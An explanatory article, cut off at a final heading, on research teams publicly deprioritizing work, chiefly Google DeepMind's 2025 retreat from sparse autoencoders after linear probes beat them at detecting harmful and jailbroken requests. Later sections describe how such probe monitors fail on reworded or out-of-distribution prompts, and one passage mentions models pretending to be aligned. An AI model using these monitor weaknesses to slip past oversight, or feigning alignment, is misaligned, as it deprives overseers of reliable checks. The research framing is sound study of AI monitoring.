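# Public deprioritization announcements in AI alignment research

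## Background: interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probes

In a deprioritization announcement, a research team publicly says that it is reducing its work on a research direction and explains why. In the best-known case in AI alignment, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in March 2025 that it was cutting back on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a neural network's internal state into readable parts. Understanding that case requires some knowledge of interpretability, sparse autoencoders, and a much simpler competing tool, the linear probe.

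### The field and how it publishes

Alignment research tries to make AI systems produce the outcomes people want and avoid harmful ones. Researchers work on it at AI companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic, at non-profits, at universities, and in training programmes such as MATS, where established researchers supervise newcomers. The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a forum post that estimates staff numbers for each organisation, put the total at about 600 full-time technical researchers in 67 active organisations, with interpretability among the three largest areas. A commenter noticed that the author kept revising past figures upward, and suggested that the true number might be one and a half times or twice as large.

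Much of what alignment researchers write never becomes a journal article. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site, and 707 full-length preprints. The forum had opened only in October 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page. Kirchner and colleagues attributed the habit of publishing informally to a wish for speed, and thought it made the field hard for newcomers to survey. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work in preprints, but applied teams post on the forum too. In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted a batch of short write-ups there that fell below its bar for a paper. Some reported negative results, meaning that a method did not do what its users hoped or did no better than a simpler one. The team asked readers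 to treat the write-ups like ideas from a colleague at a lab meeting.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes much of its interpretability work on its own website. Its largest paper on sparse autoencoders, *Scaling Monosemanticity* by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, appeared there in May 2024 but did not appear on a preprint server until 28 May 2026. Surveys that start from papers therefore miss a good deal of this work. *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, built by following citations, and concedes that the database underrepresents blog posts.

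### Activations and the trouble with neurons

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations. In Pythia-70M, a small model that researchers often study, the main list at each layer has 512 entries. One can picture this list as an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions.

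Researchers can record every neuron in a language model at once, and silence or stimulate any of them, as Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out. Interpreting a model one neuron at a time is still difficult, because a single neuron rarely has a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

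The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this by training tiny networks to store five input features in two dimensions. When all five features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important, each on its own axis. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

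This crowding works because features that are rarely present rarely collide, and because a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles. It also helps explain why a single neuron can respond to several unrelated features. The neurons' axes come from the network's architecture and the feature directions come from training, and the two need not match, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear what carries over from toy networks to real ones.

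### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts are directions, and there are more of them than neurons, researchers must recover the directions from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained, without labels, to reconstruct activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is called a latent and ideally stands for one concept. Many papers say "feature" instead, but that word has several meanings in the field, so *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes the preference for "latent".

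Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use about the simplest version. They run a language model over ordinary text and save the activations from one layer. An encoder then turns each activation $x$ into a longer list $c$, with one number per latent:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$$

Each row of the matrix $M$ is the direction of one latent, $b$ is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions $f_i$, each multiplied by the strength of its latent, so that $\hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i$. Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to make this loss small:

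$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|c\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' strengths, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses. The researcher wants to limit the number of active latents, but a count changes in jumps and gives the training procedure no slope to follow, so the second term uses the sum instead. The SAE could reduce this sum without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by fixing every direction at length one.

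A toy case with three latents illustrates both terms. Its geometry comes from Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. A network with two neurons stores three concepts, red, green and blue, as the arrows $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which are 120 degrees apart. Suppose an SAE has found exactly these directions and has zero offsets.

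Dark red, which is red at strength 1/3 and nothing else, produces the activation $(\tfrac13, 0)$. The encoder measures the overlap with each arrow and gets 1/3 for red and −1/6 for the other two. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the red latent stays on, and the reconstruction is exact. The loss is $\alpha/3$.

But a salmon colour, with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3 each, produces the same activation. Both colours describe $(\tfrac13, 0)$ exactly, so the loss differs only in its second term, which is $7\alpha/3$ for salmon and $\alpha/3$ for dark red. The SAE will therefore output dark red, which is wrong whenever the input was salmon. The method assumes that few concepts are present at once.

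Even when the bet is good, some error remains because the arrows are not at right angles and so interfere. Red and green together, each at strength 1, give $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The overlaps are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the right two latents activate, but at half strength, and the squared error is 1/4.

To find out what a latent means, someone has to look at the texts that activate it and guess. Cunningham and colleagues automated this with a language model, which writes a description of the latent and then uses it to predict the latent's activity on other text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Among the first five latents of one dictionary, the description "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and one for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55.

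### Linear probes, baselines and out-of-distribution tests

A linear probe starts from the other end. The researcher chooses a concept, collects examples and labels them, for instance as grammatical or ungrammatical sentences. The model processes each example, and the researcher saves an activation $h$ and fits one weight per entry, plus an offset:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Fitting the probe means choosing $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) also adds a small penalty on large weights. A probe for red in the two-neuron network would need two weights, an offset, and examples that somebody has labeled as red or not red.

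Probes go back at least to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which compared them to thermometers because they take a reading at some point in a network without changing it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99 per cent on the raw input to 31 per cent at the last layer listed. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google team has since added probes to live deployments of the company's Gemini models.

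A probe needs labels and a chosen concept. An SAE needs neither, so it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. When the concept is already known and labels exist, the probe has the advantage because it fits that concept directly, while the SAE's dictionary may not contain it. Google DeepMind's 2025 experiment tested the two methods on this kind of problem.

A probe's score means little without a baseline, a simpler method to compare it with. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a hypothetical score of 87.8 is high or low. Alain and Bengio found that passing images from a standard set of handwritten digits through an untrained network reduced a probe's error from 8 per cent to 2. Anyone who saw only the 2 per cent might have credited the network with having learned something. Belinkov also cautions that a good score shows that information is present in the activations,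 but not whether the model uses it.

A probe can also detect something other than the property it was trained to detect. Researchers usually check for this with out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, which use data that differ in kind from the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained in 2023 to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann later found that such probes failed even on negated sentences. The probes had picked up something that matched truth in the training examples but not elsewhere. A monitor for a deployed AI system will receive inputs that its makers did not foresee, so the OOD score is arguably the first one to look at in safety work.

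### Why sparse autoencoders attracted so much effort

SAEs are older than large language models. *Position* (2025) cites work from 2011 and 2014 that trained them on small images and recovered features such as edges. They entered alignment research because of superposition, which after 2022 gave interpretability researchers a theory of why neurons were unreadable and suggested SAEs as a remedy.

Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, first tried to build networks without superposition. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, neurons still responded to several concepts, because this helps the network predict text. In their example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common concepts, the prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to one concept and about 0.7 if it responds to two. They therefore turned to decomposing trained networks. They chose a sparse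 autoencoder (SAE) over the classic algorithms for finding sparse dictionaries, partly because they worried that those algorithms were too powerful and might recover structure that the network itself could not access. The SAE was weaker, and it could handle the 8 billion activations they wanted to train on.

In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, whose affiliations included the non-profit EleutherAI and the MATS programme, reported that SAE latents in small Pythia models scored better for interpretability than neurons or the output of older statistical methods. This advantage shrank in deeper layers and had nearly disappeared by the last. The peer-reviewed version appeared at ICLR, a major machine learning conference (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents and argued that the typical latent was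 interpretable. Their language model had only one layer, and it was unclear whether the method would work on models that people actually used.

Anthropic made scaling up sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a major priority, and in May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported applying them to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product. Their largest SAE had about 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in both text and pictures. Others responded to deception, power-seeking and bioweapons, which excited people concerned with safety because such latents might let them notice a model's dangerous thoughts without having to guess them in advance. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the mere existence of these latents. They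 also reported that about 65 per cent of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning that they were never active across a sample of ten million tokens.

Google DeepMind's team was also working on SAEs, and its 2024 forum update named two main goals, scaling them to larger models and doing basic science on them. In July 2024 the company released *Gemma Scope*, a free collection of more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents, covering every layer of two of its open models. Training the collection took about 15 per cent of the computing power used to train Gemma 2 9B, the larger of the two models. Researchers without that much computing power could now start from SAEs that were already trained.

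In a January 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues described sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, as the most popular unsupervised way to decompose neural networks. They also reported its defects. When researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. SAEs trained on general text tended to lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, although SAEs trained on chat data had one. The review also noted that researchers still fairly rarely tested interpretability methods against strong baselines on practical tasks that hadn't been chosen to favor those methods.

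## What a deprioritization announcement is

A deprioritization announcement is a public statement in which a team reports that it is reducing its own work on something and gives a reason. A forum post counts as public, but a remark at a lab meeting does not. The reduction can be partial, such as a cut from four researchers to one, or a full stop. Any kind of reason counts, including "Our only engineer has left."

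### Five things such a statement may contain

Suppose a team spends a year on a new method for detecting when a language model is lying, then posts an announcement. It might begin by reporting that a linear probe caught more lies than the new method did on five test sets. Anyone with the data can rerun that comparison.

The team may also judge the method overall, for instance by saying that it will probably never beat probes where labelled examples exist. This judgement covers far more than the five test sets, so a reader can accept the finding and still reject the judgement.

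The team has also decided to move two of its three researchers to other projects. That decision depends on both how good the method is and what else those two people could be doing, so a team can sensibly leave a method that it still thinks well of.

Advice to others, such as a suggestion that newcomers pick a different first project, requires further argument because readers have different skills, computing resources and alternatives. Finally, the team may state a condition for return, meaning a finding or event that would lead it to resume the work. In this example, the condition might be a version of the method that beats the probe on out-of-distribution data.

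A deprioritization announcement needs only the decision to deprioritize the work and some reason for it. The reason is usually a finding or a judgement, but it can be something else. Advice and a condition for returning to the work are optional.

Different evidence bears on each of the five parts, so it helps to assess them separately. A failed replication would undermine the finding, while a success on a quite different task would undermine the judgement but not the finding. If the two researchers' new projects went well, neither result would show that they should have stayed where they were. The question "was the announcement right?" can therefore have up to five answers, and two people who disagree about it may be discussing different parts.

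### Negative results, retractions and critiques

A paper that reports a negative result contains a finding and often a judgement, but no decision about future work. The researchers may continue with the method, perhaps to fix what went wrong. Google DeepMind's March 2025 statement on SAEs differs from the negative results in its 2024 write-ups because the team also said what it would do less of.

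A deprioritization announcement differs from a retraction, in which authors withdraw a finding because it was wrong. A team that deprioritizes a method normally stands by the negative findings that led it to cut back. If it later retracted them, it would lose a reason for having stopped. Its earlier papers stand too. If a team stops training SAEs, the latents it described last year are no less real, so it is a mistake to read the announcement as a retraction of everything the team published on the subject.

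An outsider's critique can contain a finding, a judgement and advice, but not a decision, because the critic has no work on the method to cut. A team that gives up a method it has put work into is reversing its own earlier choice, which a critic doesn't have to do. But the team's decision may depend on things unrelated to the method, such as who was about to leave. *Methodology*, the page that explains how the 2025 edition of a yearly review of technical AI safety was done, notes that technical critiques are somewhat rare, although the reviewers looked for them systematically.

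### Three hard cases

A funder's withdrawal and the closure of a team without published reasons also resemble deprioritization announcements. Real examples of these, and of a change of strategy at a research organisation, fit the definitions less neatly. The table sorts one case of each by the five parts.

| | MIRI's strategy update, 2024 | Good Ventures' update, 2024 | OpenAI's mission alignment team, 2026 |
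|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Observations about AI progress and public opinion, but no test of a method | None about the causes it left | None |
| Judgement | Yes, of technical alignment work as a whole | Expressly disclaimed | None |
| Decision | Research ranks below policy and communications, with no clear cut | Yes, about grants | Yes, but OpenAI only confirmed it to reporters |
| Advice to others | Partly, as the view of two senior figures | An invitation to other donors to step in | None |
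| Condition for return | Implied at most | None | None |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that turned to the alignment problem around 2003. In its 2024 strategy update, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that two of its objectives, policy and communications, would probably take priority over the third, research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. Bourgon gave three reasons for the change. Bourgon thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-4 and its predecessor had also impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, and the public and policymakers were more receptive to warnings than MIRI had expected.

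This is a judgement about an entire field and the time it has left, not a result about a research method. Someone could accept it and still think highly of any particular line of work. Bourgon also came close to giving advice when he reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's two best-known researchers, thought humanity should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. But he presented this as their view and noted that hopes for the alternative varied within MIRI.

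The decision is harder to classify because MIRI moved research down its list but also promised to continue its alignment research and expand the research team. If an organisation's research grows but its communications grow faster, its priorities have changed but it hasn't reduced anything. On a strict reading, the update therefore falls just outside the definition. MIRI's 2020 update, in which it called a research push begun in 2017 largely a failure, fits better.

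An organization can stop supporting research that some of its own staff still value. In 2024, MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the mathematical theory of how an intelligent agent reasons and acts. A MIRI staff member explained that the leadership did not have enough hope in this research to keep supporting it, but personally thought it was good that the research existed. Some readers were baffled. They argued that a halt in AI development is useful mainly if somebody uses the extra time, and that this looked like the research to use it for. Bourgon had written that technical work would struggle to produce results unless policy gave the field more time. This implies that the research would become more valuable if policy succeeded, but it does not commit MIRI to resuming it.

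Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, gives most of its money on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants. It explained that each new cause took up its leaders' time and that they had taken on too many. It wrote that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and hoped that other donors would take over some of the opportunities.

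A large funder's announcement that it is cutting back has the form of a deprioritization announcement, with a decision and a reason, but the work belongs to other people. Researchers who disagree with the decision may have to stop anyway, whereas everyone else can continue when a research team cuts back its own work.

Readers also doubted that Good Ventures had made no judgement about the causes. It had written that it wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders felt "more bought in" to, and one commenter on the EA Forum took the talk of limited capacity as a euphemism for not believing in the causes. Moskovitz's replies gave this reading some support. He said, for example, that he had less conviction about insect welfare than about the welfare of chickens, cows or pigs, and that he could be convinced but had not been yet. A funder can lack both time and conviction, but an outsider reading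 only the statement would have learned about the lack of time.

The 2024 statement affected research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern, among other areas. In October 2025, Good Ventures became willing to fund that work again. Nobody in the field could have planned for this from the statement, because it didn't say what would lead funding to resume or even list the causes it covered.

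In the OpenAI case there was no statement to analyse. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported, in February 2026, that the company had closed the team in the preceding weeks and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team since September 2024, became "chief futurist". In OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, an issue of a company newsletter from the same week, Achiam described the new job at length and mentioned having been "most recently" Head of Mission Alignment, but did not say that the team no longer existed.

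According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI attributed the change to routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company, and a spokesperson said that the team's members were doing similar work in other roles, without specifying which. If so, it is not clear that OpenAI reduced anything except the number of teams. OpenAI has also described the team's purpose in different ways. In Data Phoenix, it describes a support function that helped employees and the public understand OpenAI's mission. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes a description in which the team's job was to make OpenAI's systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Closing the team would be a change in communications if the first description is right, but a change in safety research if the second is. Achiam's departure a few months later didn't clear this up. He told staff that no one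 incident was behind it, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of a report in Wired.

### Why silence is the usual alternative

Nobody can count the projects that end without an announcement, but people who try to map the field regularly encounter them. Arb Research, which produces the yearly review mentioned above, aims to record "things which didn't pan out" along with current work. For 2025 its reviewers sorted about 800 links into some 70 research agendas. According to *Methodology*, they moved agendas with no public output that year to the bottom of the list and put those they knew to be inactive in a "Graveyard". For most of these they also contacted the people involved to ask about work they might have missed, which suggests that the published record was not enough.

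An agenda can go a year without a paper for many reasons. The idea may have failed, the one person who understood it may have taken another job, or the team may be working in private, slowly, or under a new name. Suppose that nine out of ten failed directions go quiet, and that nine out of ten promising ones do too when their lead researcher leaves. Then silence doesn't help an outsider tell whether a direction failed or lost its lead researcher. A two-line post would, so an announcement can be informative even if it reports no finding. If a team writes "We stopped because our engineer left," the next team learns that the question is still open.

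Teams nonetheless have good reasons not to announce that they have stopped working on something. Often they never explicitly decide to stop. A researcher takes up something else for a month and never goes back, and by the time anyone notices, the person who could have explained why may work somewhere else. Writing the explanation also takes time from the new project and mostly benefits people outside the team.

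An announcement also invites argument. The brief statement from Good Ventures drew more than 140 comments on the EA Forum, and Moskovitz spent hours replying to them. When asked why the foundation had not explained itself more thoroughly there, he said, in effect, that it had tried that before. A foundation that gives away large sums attracts more argument than a team of six researchers would, but both have this reason not to make an announcement. Companies may also worry about competitors and the press.

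When an organization doesn't announce a change, even the basic facts can be disputed. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report and then added the company's reply, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". Both sides agreed that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that its research leaders in these areas all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two sides disagreed about whether this arrangement still counted as a team. There would have been much less to dispute if OpenAI had published a dated statement in July setting out who would do what from then on.

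### A habit or a norm

Announcing a deprioritization is a norm, rather than a habit of certain teams, if people criticise teams that stop work without announcing it. This is a better test than counting announcements, because a few conscientious teams could make many of them even if nobody minded when other teams didn't.

What evidence there is points mostly to a habit. The same names recur. MIRI explained changes of direction in both 2020 and 2024, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team followed its March 2025 statement with an account of a broader pivot that December. The reception of MIRI's 2024 update is suggestive too. Several commenters praised its humility, and people don't usually congratulate someone for doing what everyone is obliged to do. (Some of them simply liked the new strategy, so this should not carry much weight.)

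There are signs of something stronger. Readers complained that Good Ventures had not said which sub-causes it was leaving, and one called this a glaring omission. Others began to compile the list themselves from what they had heard, starting with wild animal welfare, invertebrates and digital minds. Such criticism of a breach is the kind of evidence one would look for, but its target was a funder that many of the readers' organisations depended on, and that funder had made an announcement. OpenAI also drew criticism. AInauten saw a pattern in which safety staff leave, change roles or end up in teams that later disappear. That complaint is about the company's commitment to safety, not about a failure to report which lines of research had worked.

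People seem to expect explanations when money or a safety commitment goes away. A similar expectation about research methods would need someone to enforce it. Funders could ask for a closing note with the final report on a grant, and say publicly when they didn't get one. Hiring committees could give credit for a clear account of why a project ended. Reviewers could list the reason each agenda stopped, and mark those with no reason given. The Graveyard is a start because it makes some of the stops visible. Outsiders who think a project is still running can't reproach the team for abandoning it in silence.

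## The Google DeepMind statement of March 2025

In March 2025, eight members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, including Smith and Rajamanoharan, published a long forum post of research write-ups. Near the top, they announced that they were deprioritising fundamental research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Seven of the eight had also worked on Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind had released eight months earlier.

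### Why the team wanted a test

The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs without learning whether they worked. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers could not check an SAE's dictionary against one. They instead measured how accurately an SAE rebuilt the model's activations with a given number of active latents, and designed new versions to improve that accuracy. The team later regretted this, writing in Google DeepMind's December 2025 strategy document, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it could not say how low the error had to go before an SAE became useful. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Neel Nanda (2025), said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024.

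Smith and colleagues inspected SAE latents by eye and found far more structure than chance would produce. But on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, an arbitrary sentence would activate latents that did not quite fit any clear description, and weak activations often made no sense. Latents also suffered from absorption, in which a general latent, such as one for words beginning with "w", fails to activate on a particular word because a more specific latent activates instead. Smith and colleagues concluded that current SAEs were far from recovering a model's true set of concepts, and they were unsure whether a model has such a set.

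An imperfect SAE can still be useful. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is only pretending to be aligned may need only a decent approximation of what it is computing. The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with problems that hard, they should already make something possible that was difficult without them. It therefore looked for a downstream task, meaning one that can be described without mentioning interpretability, and a well-implemented baseline to compare against. Beating the baseline would have counted in the SAE's favour, as would coming close to it while working in a noticeably different way. If the SAE failed, the task could still be used to test later SAEs.

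The team wanted an objectively scored task that other people cared about and on which SAEs might have an advantage. It chose detecting harmful requests in data unlike the probes' training data. A linear probe can use every entry of an activation, including those that reflect coincidental patterns in the training data. A probe restricted to a few interpretable SAE latents is less able to learn such patterns, so the team expected it to generalize better.

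### How the experiment worked

Each probe's task was to detect whether a chatbot user was asking for something harmful. The labels were based only on the request, so a harmful request was labeled harmful even when a trick got the model to comply.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. The two are easy to tell apart because most of the harmful prompts contain alarming words. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to harmful requests. Jailbreaks are text used to get around a model's safety training, and they can disguise what the user wants. The team also put alarming text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in it. A probe that only detects alarming words misclassifies those prompts.

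The team took the prompts for the out-of-distribution (OOD) set from different sources: AdvBench (another set of harmful requests), a benchmark of requests that sound toxic but aren't, and an internal chat dataset. Two of the six jailbreaks appeared only in this set, as did two of the harmless tasks, repeating the text in capitals and listing synonyms for its key words. Where the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, it put the weaker ones in the training set to make the OOD test harder. The final dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 OOD examples.

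The team probed the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and probes worked most reliably at layer 20, roughly halfway through the network. Taking the highest probe reading across all the prompt's tokens generally worked best, but reading only the token that closes the user's turn did about as well. The team suspected that the model gathers information about the whole prompt at that token.

The baseline was an ordinary linear probe, which the team called dense because it has a weight for every entry of the activation. The team compared it with a sparse probe that takes only $k$ latents of an SAE as input, with $k$ between 1 and 50. They chose the latents either by ranking them by how much their values differed between harmful and harmless training prompts, or by fitting a probe with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The two methods gave similar results.

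The team also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in place of the activation itself. Because the reconstruction is a sum of latent directions $f_i$ with strengths $c_i$, such a probe computes

$$w \cdot \hat{x} + b = \sum_i c_i \,(w \cdot f_i) + b$$

and can therefore use every active latent at once. If it does worse than a probe on the original activation, the SAE has thrown away something useful about harmfulness, and nobody can blame the choice of too few latents. Such a probe has little practical use, since anyone who can compute the reconstruction already has the activation. Its value is diagnostic.

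The team was disappointed by its first results and wondered whether its test was unfair to the SAEs. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on general text formatted as user prompts, not on the model's responses, so they might have missed concepts that matter mainly in chat. The team tried training new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuning the old ones on it, which helped about equally. It also tried resetting some of the latents to free them for new concepts, and mixing the probes' prompts into the SAE training data. Neither made a clear difference, perhaps because the measurements were noisy. The team reported its main results with the fine-tuned SAEs because they were the quickest to work with.

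### The results

The results are in AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

| | Training data | New prompts of the same kind | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense linear probe (AUROC) | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
| Loss from probing the original SAE's reconstruction | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
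| Same loss after fine-tuning the SAE on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The dense probe was almost perfect, so even a perfect SAE could only have matched it. The reconstructions did noticeably worse. If the losses are differences in AUROC, the dense probe misranked about one OOD pair in 1,000, and the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction about one in 20. On new prompts of the familiar kind, the same SAE added only about one misranked pair in 550. Testing on familiar data alone would have suggested that it preserved practically everything relevant. Fine-tuning slightly reduced the OOD loss and slightly increased the other two losses.

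Single-latent probes were much worse than the dense probe and could not fit the training data, although the best latent from a fine-tuned SAE came close in some cases. Multi-latent probes were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but weaker on out-of-distribution ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

It is unclear how many latents a good fit took. Smith and colleagues gave a figure of about 20 in their summary, but wrote in the results section that the gap largely closes from five latents upward. They may have used different standards of fit. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison with the dense probe, because the sparse probes fell short out of distribution either way, but it matters for estimating how many latents make up the concept of harmful intent.

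The team had predicted the opposite. To explain the result, Smith and colleagues distinguished random quirks of the training examples from patterns that hold throughout the training distribution but not beyond it. Both kinds of probe did well on new prompts from that distribution, so random quirks were not the problem. The sparse probes must have relied more on patterns that stopped holding when the data changed.

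It is less clear why they did so. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle to express it with a few latents. Or it may be such a combination, but the SAE learned the component concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training could fix. The dictionary might also contain latents for accidental patterns that are as clean as those for real ones, in which case using only a few latents would not protect against relying on the accidental patterns. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these explanations were true. By the time they wrote the post, they had also become unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task, a doubt that others soon developed further.

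### The question-mark latent

SAEs were useful for checking the data. In an early version of the experiment, the team looked at the latents that best separated Alpaca from HarmBench and found that one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Alpaca contained questions, whereas the harmful examples were all instructions. A probe could score well on such data by learning that questions are harmless, but it would then miss harmful requests phrased as questions. The two datasets also differed in formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before running the final comparison.

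This makes the dense probe's win harder to interpret, because it achieved its near-perfect OOD score on data that the team had cleaned with the help of an SAE. On the original data, it would presumably have learned the same shortcuts and done worse. The cleaning helped the sparse probes too, but a person can look up what a handful of latents respond to, and can't easily do this with thousands of weights. For someone building a monitor, it might be more useful to compare a researcher who has both tools with one who has only the probe, which the team did not do.

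SAEs may not have been necessary to find the error, however. Smith and colleagues wrote that, with linear probes alone, they might never have noticed it short of reading the prompts by hand, but elsewhere they thought they could plausibly have found it without SAEs, given more time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), which shares two authors with the statement, found that simple methods without SAEs could also expose spurious correlations. One such method is to run a linear probe over a large body of ordinary text and read the highest-scoring passages. If they are full of question marks, the probe has learned the wrong thing.

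If someone has already trained an SAE, using it for this purpose takes little extra work. The SAE can come from a different model than the one being monitored, because the flaw is in the data. A team could inspect its prompts with Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope, fix what it finds, and then train a probe on a much larger model.

### How far the probe's score carries

Smith and colleagues also concluded from the experiment that linear probes take little compute and work very well, and suggested using them to monitor frontier models. Later studies give reasons for caution about the near-perfect score. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate Alpaca from various sets of malicious prompts. Accuracy exceeded 98 per cent on familiar data. On the harmful prompts of HarmBench and AdvBench, which were not in the training data, it fell below 45 per cent for every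 model and to zero for one Gemma 3 model.

The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while accuracy requires a cut-off. Suppose a probe gives harmful training prompts 0.9 and harmless ones 0.1, so its user sets the cut-off at 0.5. On new data, every harmful prompt gets 0.4 and every harmless one 0.05. The AUROC is a perfect 1.0, but the probe flags nothing. A high OOD AUROC shows that a good cut-off exists, but anyone deploying the probe as a monitor has to choose the cut-off in advance.

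That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also found that their probes relied on phrasing. When they replaced the harmful content of prompts with harmless content, such as changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread, the probes still classified most of the results as malicious. When they reworded the harmless prompts, the probes mostly got them right. Their setup differed from Google DeepMind's in that they read the model's last layer and trained on one malicious dataset at a time, whereas Google DeepMind's training set included disguised harmful prompts and alarming but harmless ones.

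In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on only 450 prompts, though the set was designed so that harmful and harmless prompts shared the same alarming words. On a separate benchmark, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of benign requests that sounded harmful. Google DeepMind's out-of-distribution set also included such prompts, and its probe ranked them almost perfectly, so results for one probe evidently don't carry over to another with different training data.

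Four of the statement's eight authors later worked on probes for Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, where averaging across the prompt can hide a harmful passage. Using the strongest signal in the prompt instead of the average helped, as did more varied training data. The best system used a probe for clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent, to a full language model. It made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, and cost far less than using the language model for everything. The suggestion about monitoring was therefore a good one, although a production probe needed considerably more work than the 2025 score implied.

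### What the statement committed the team to

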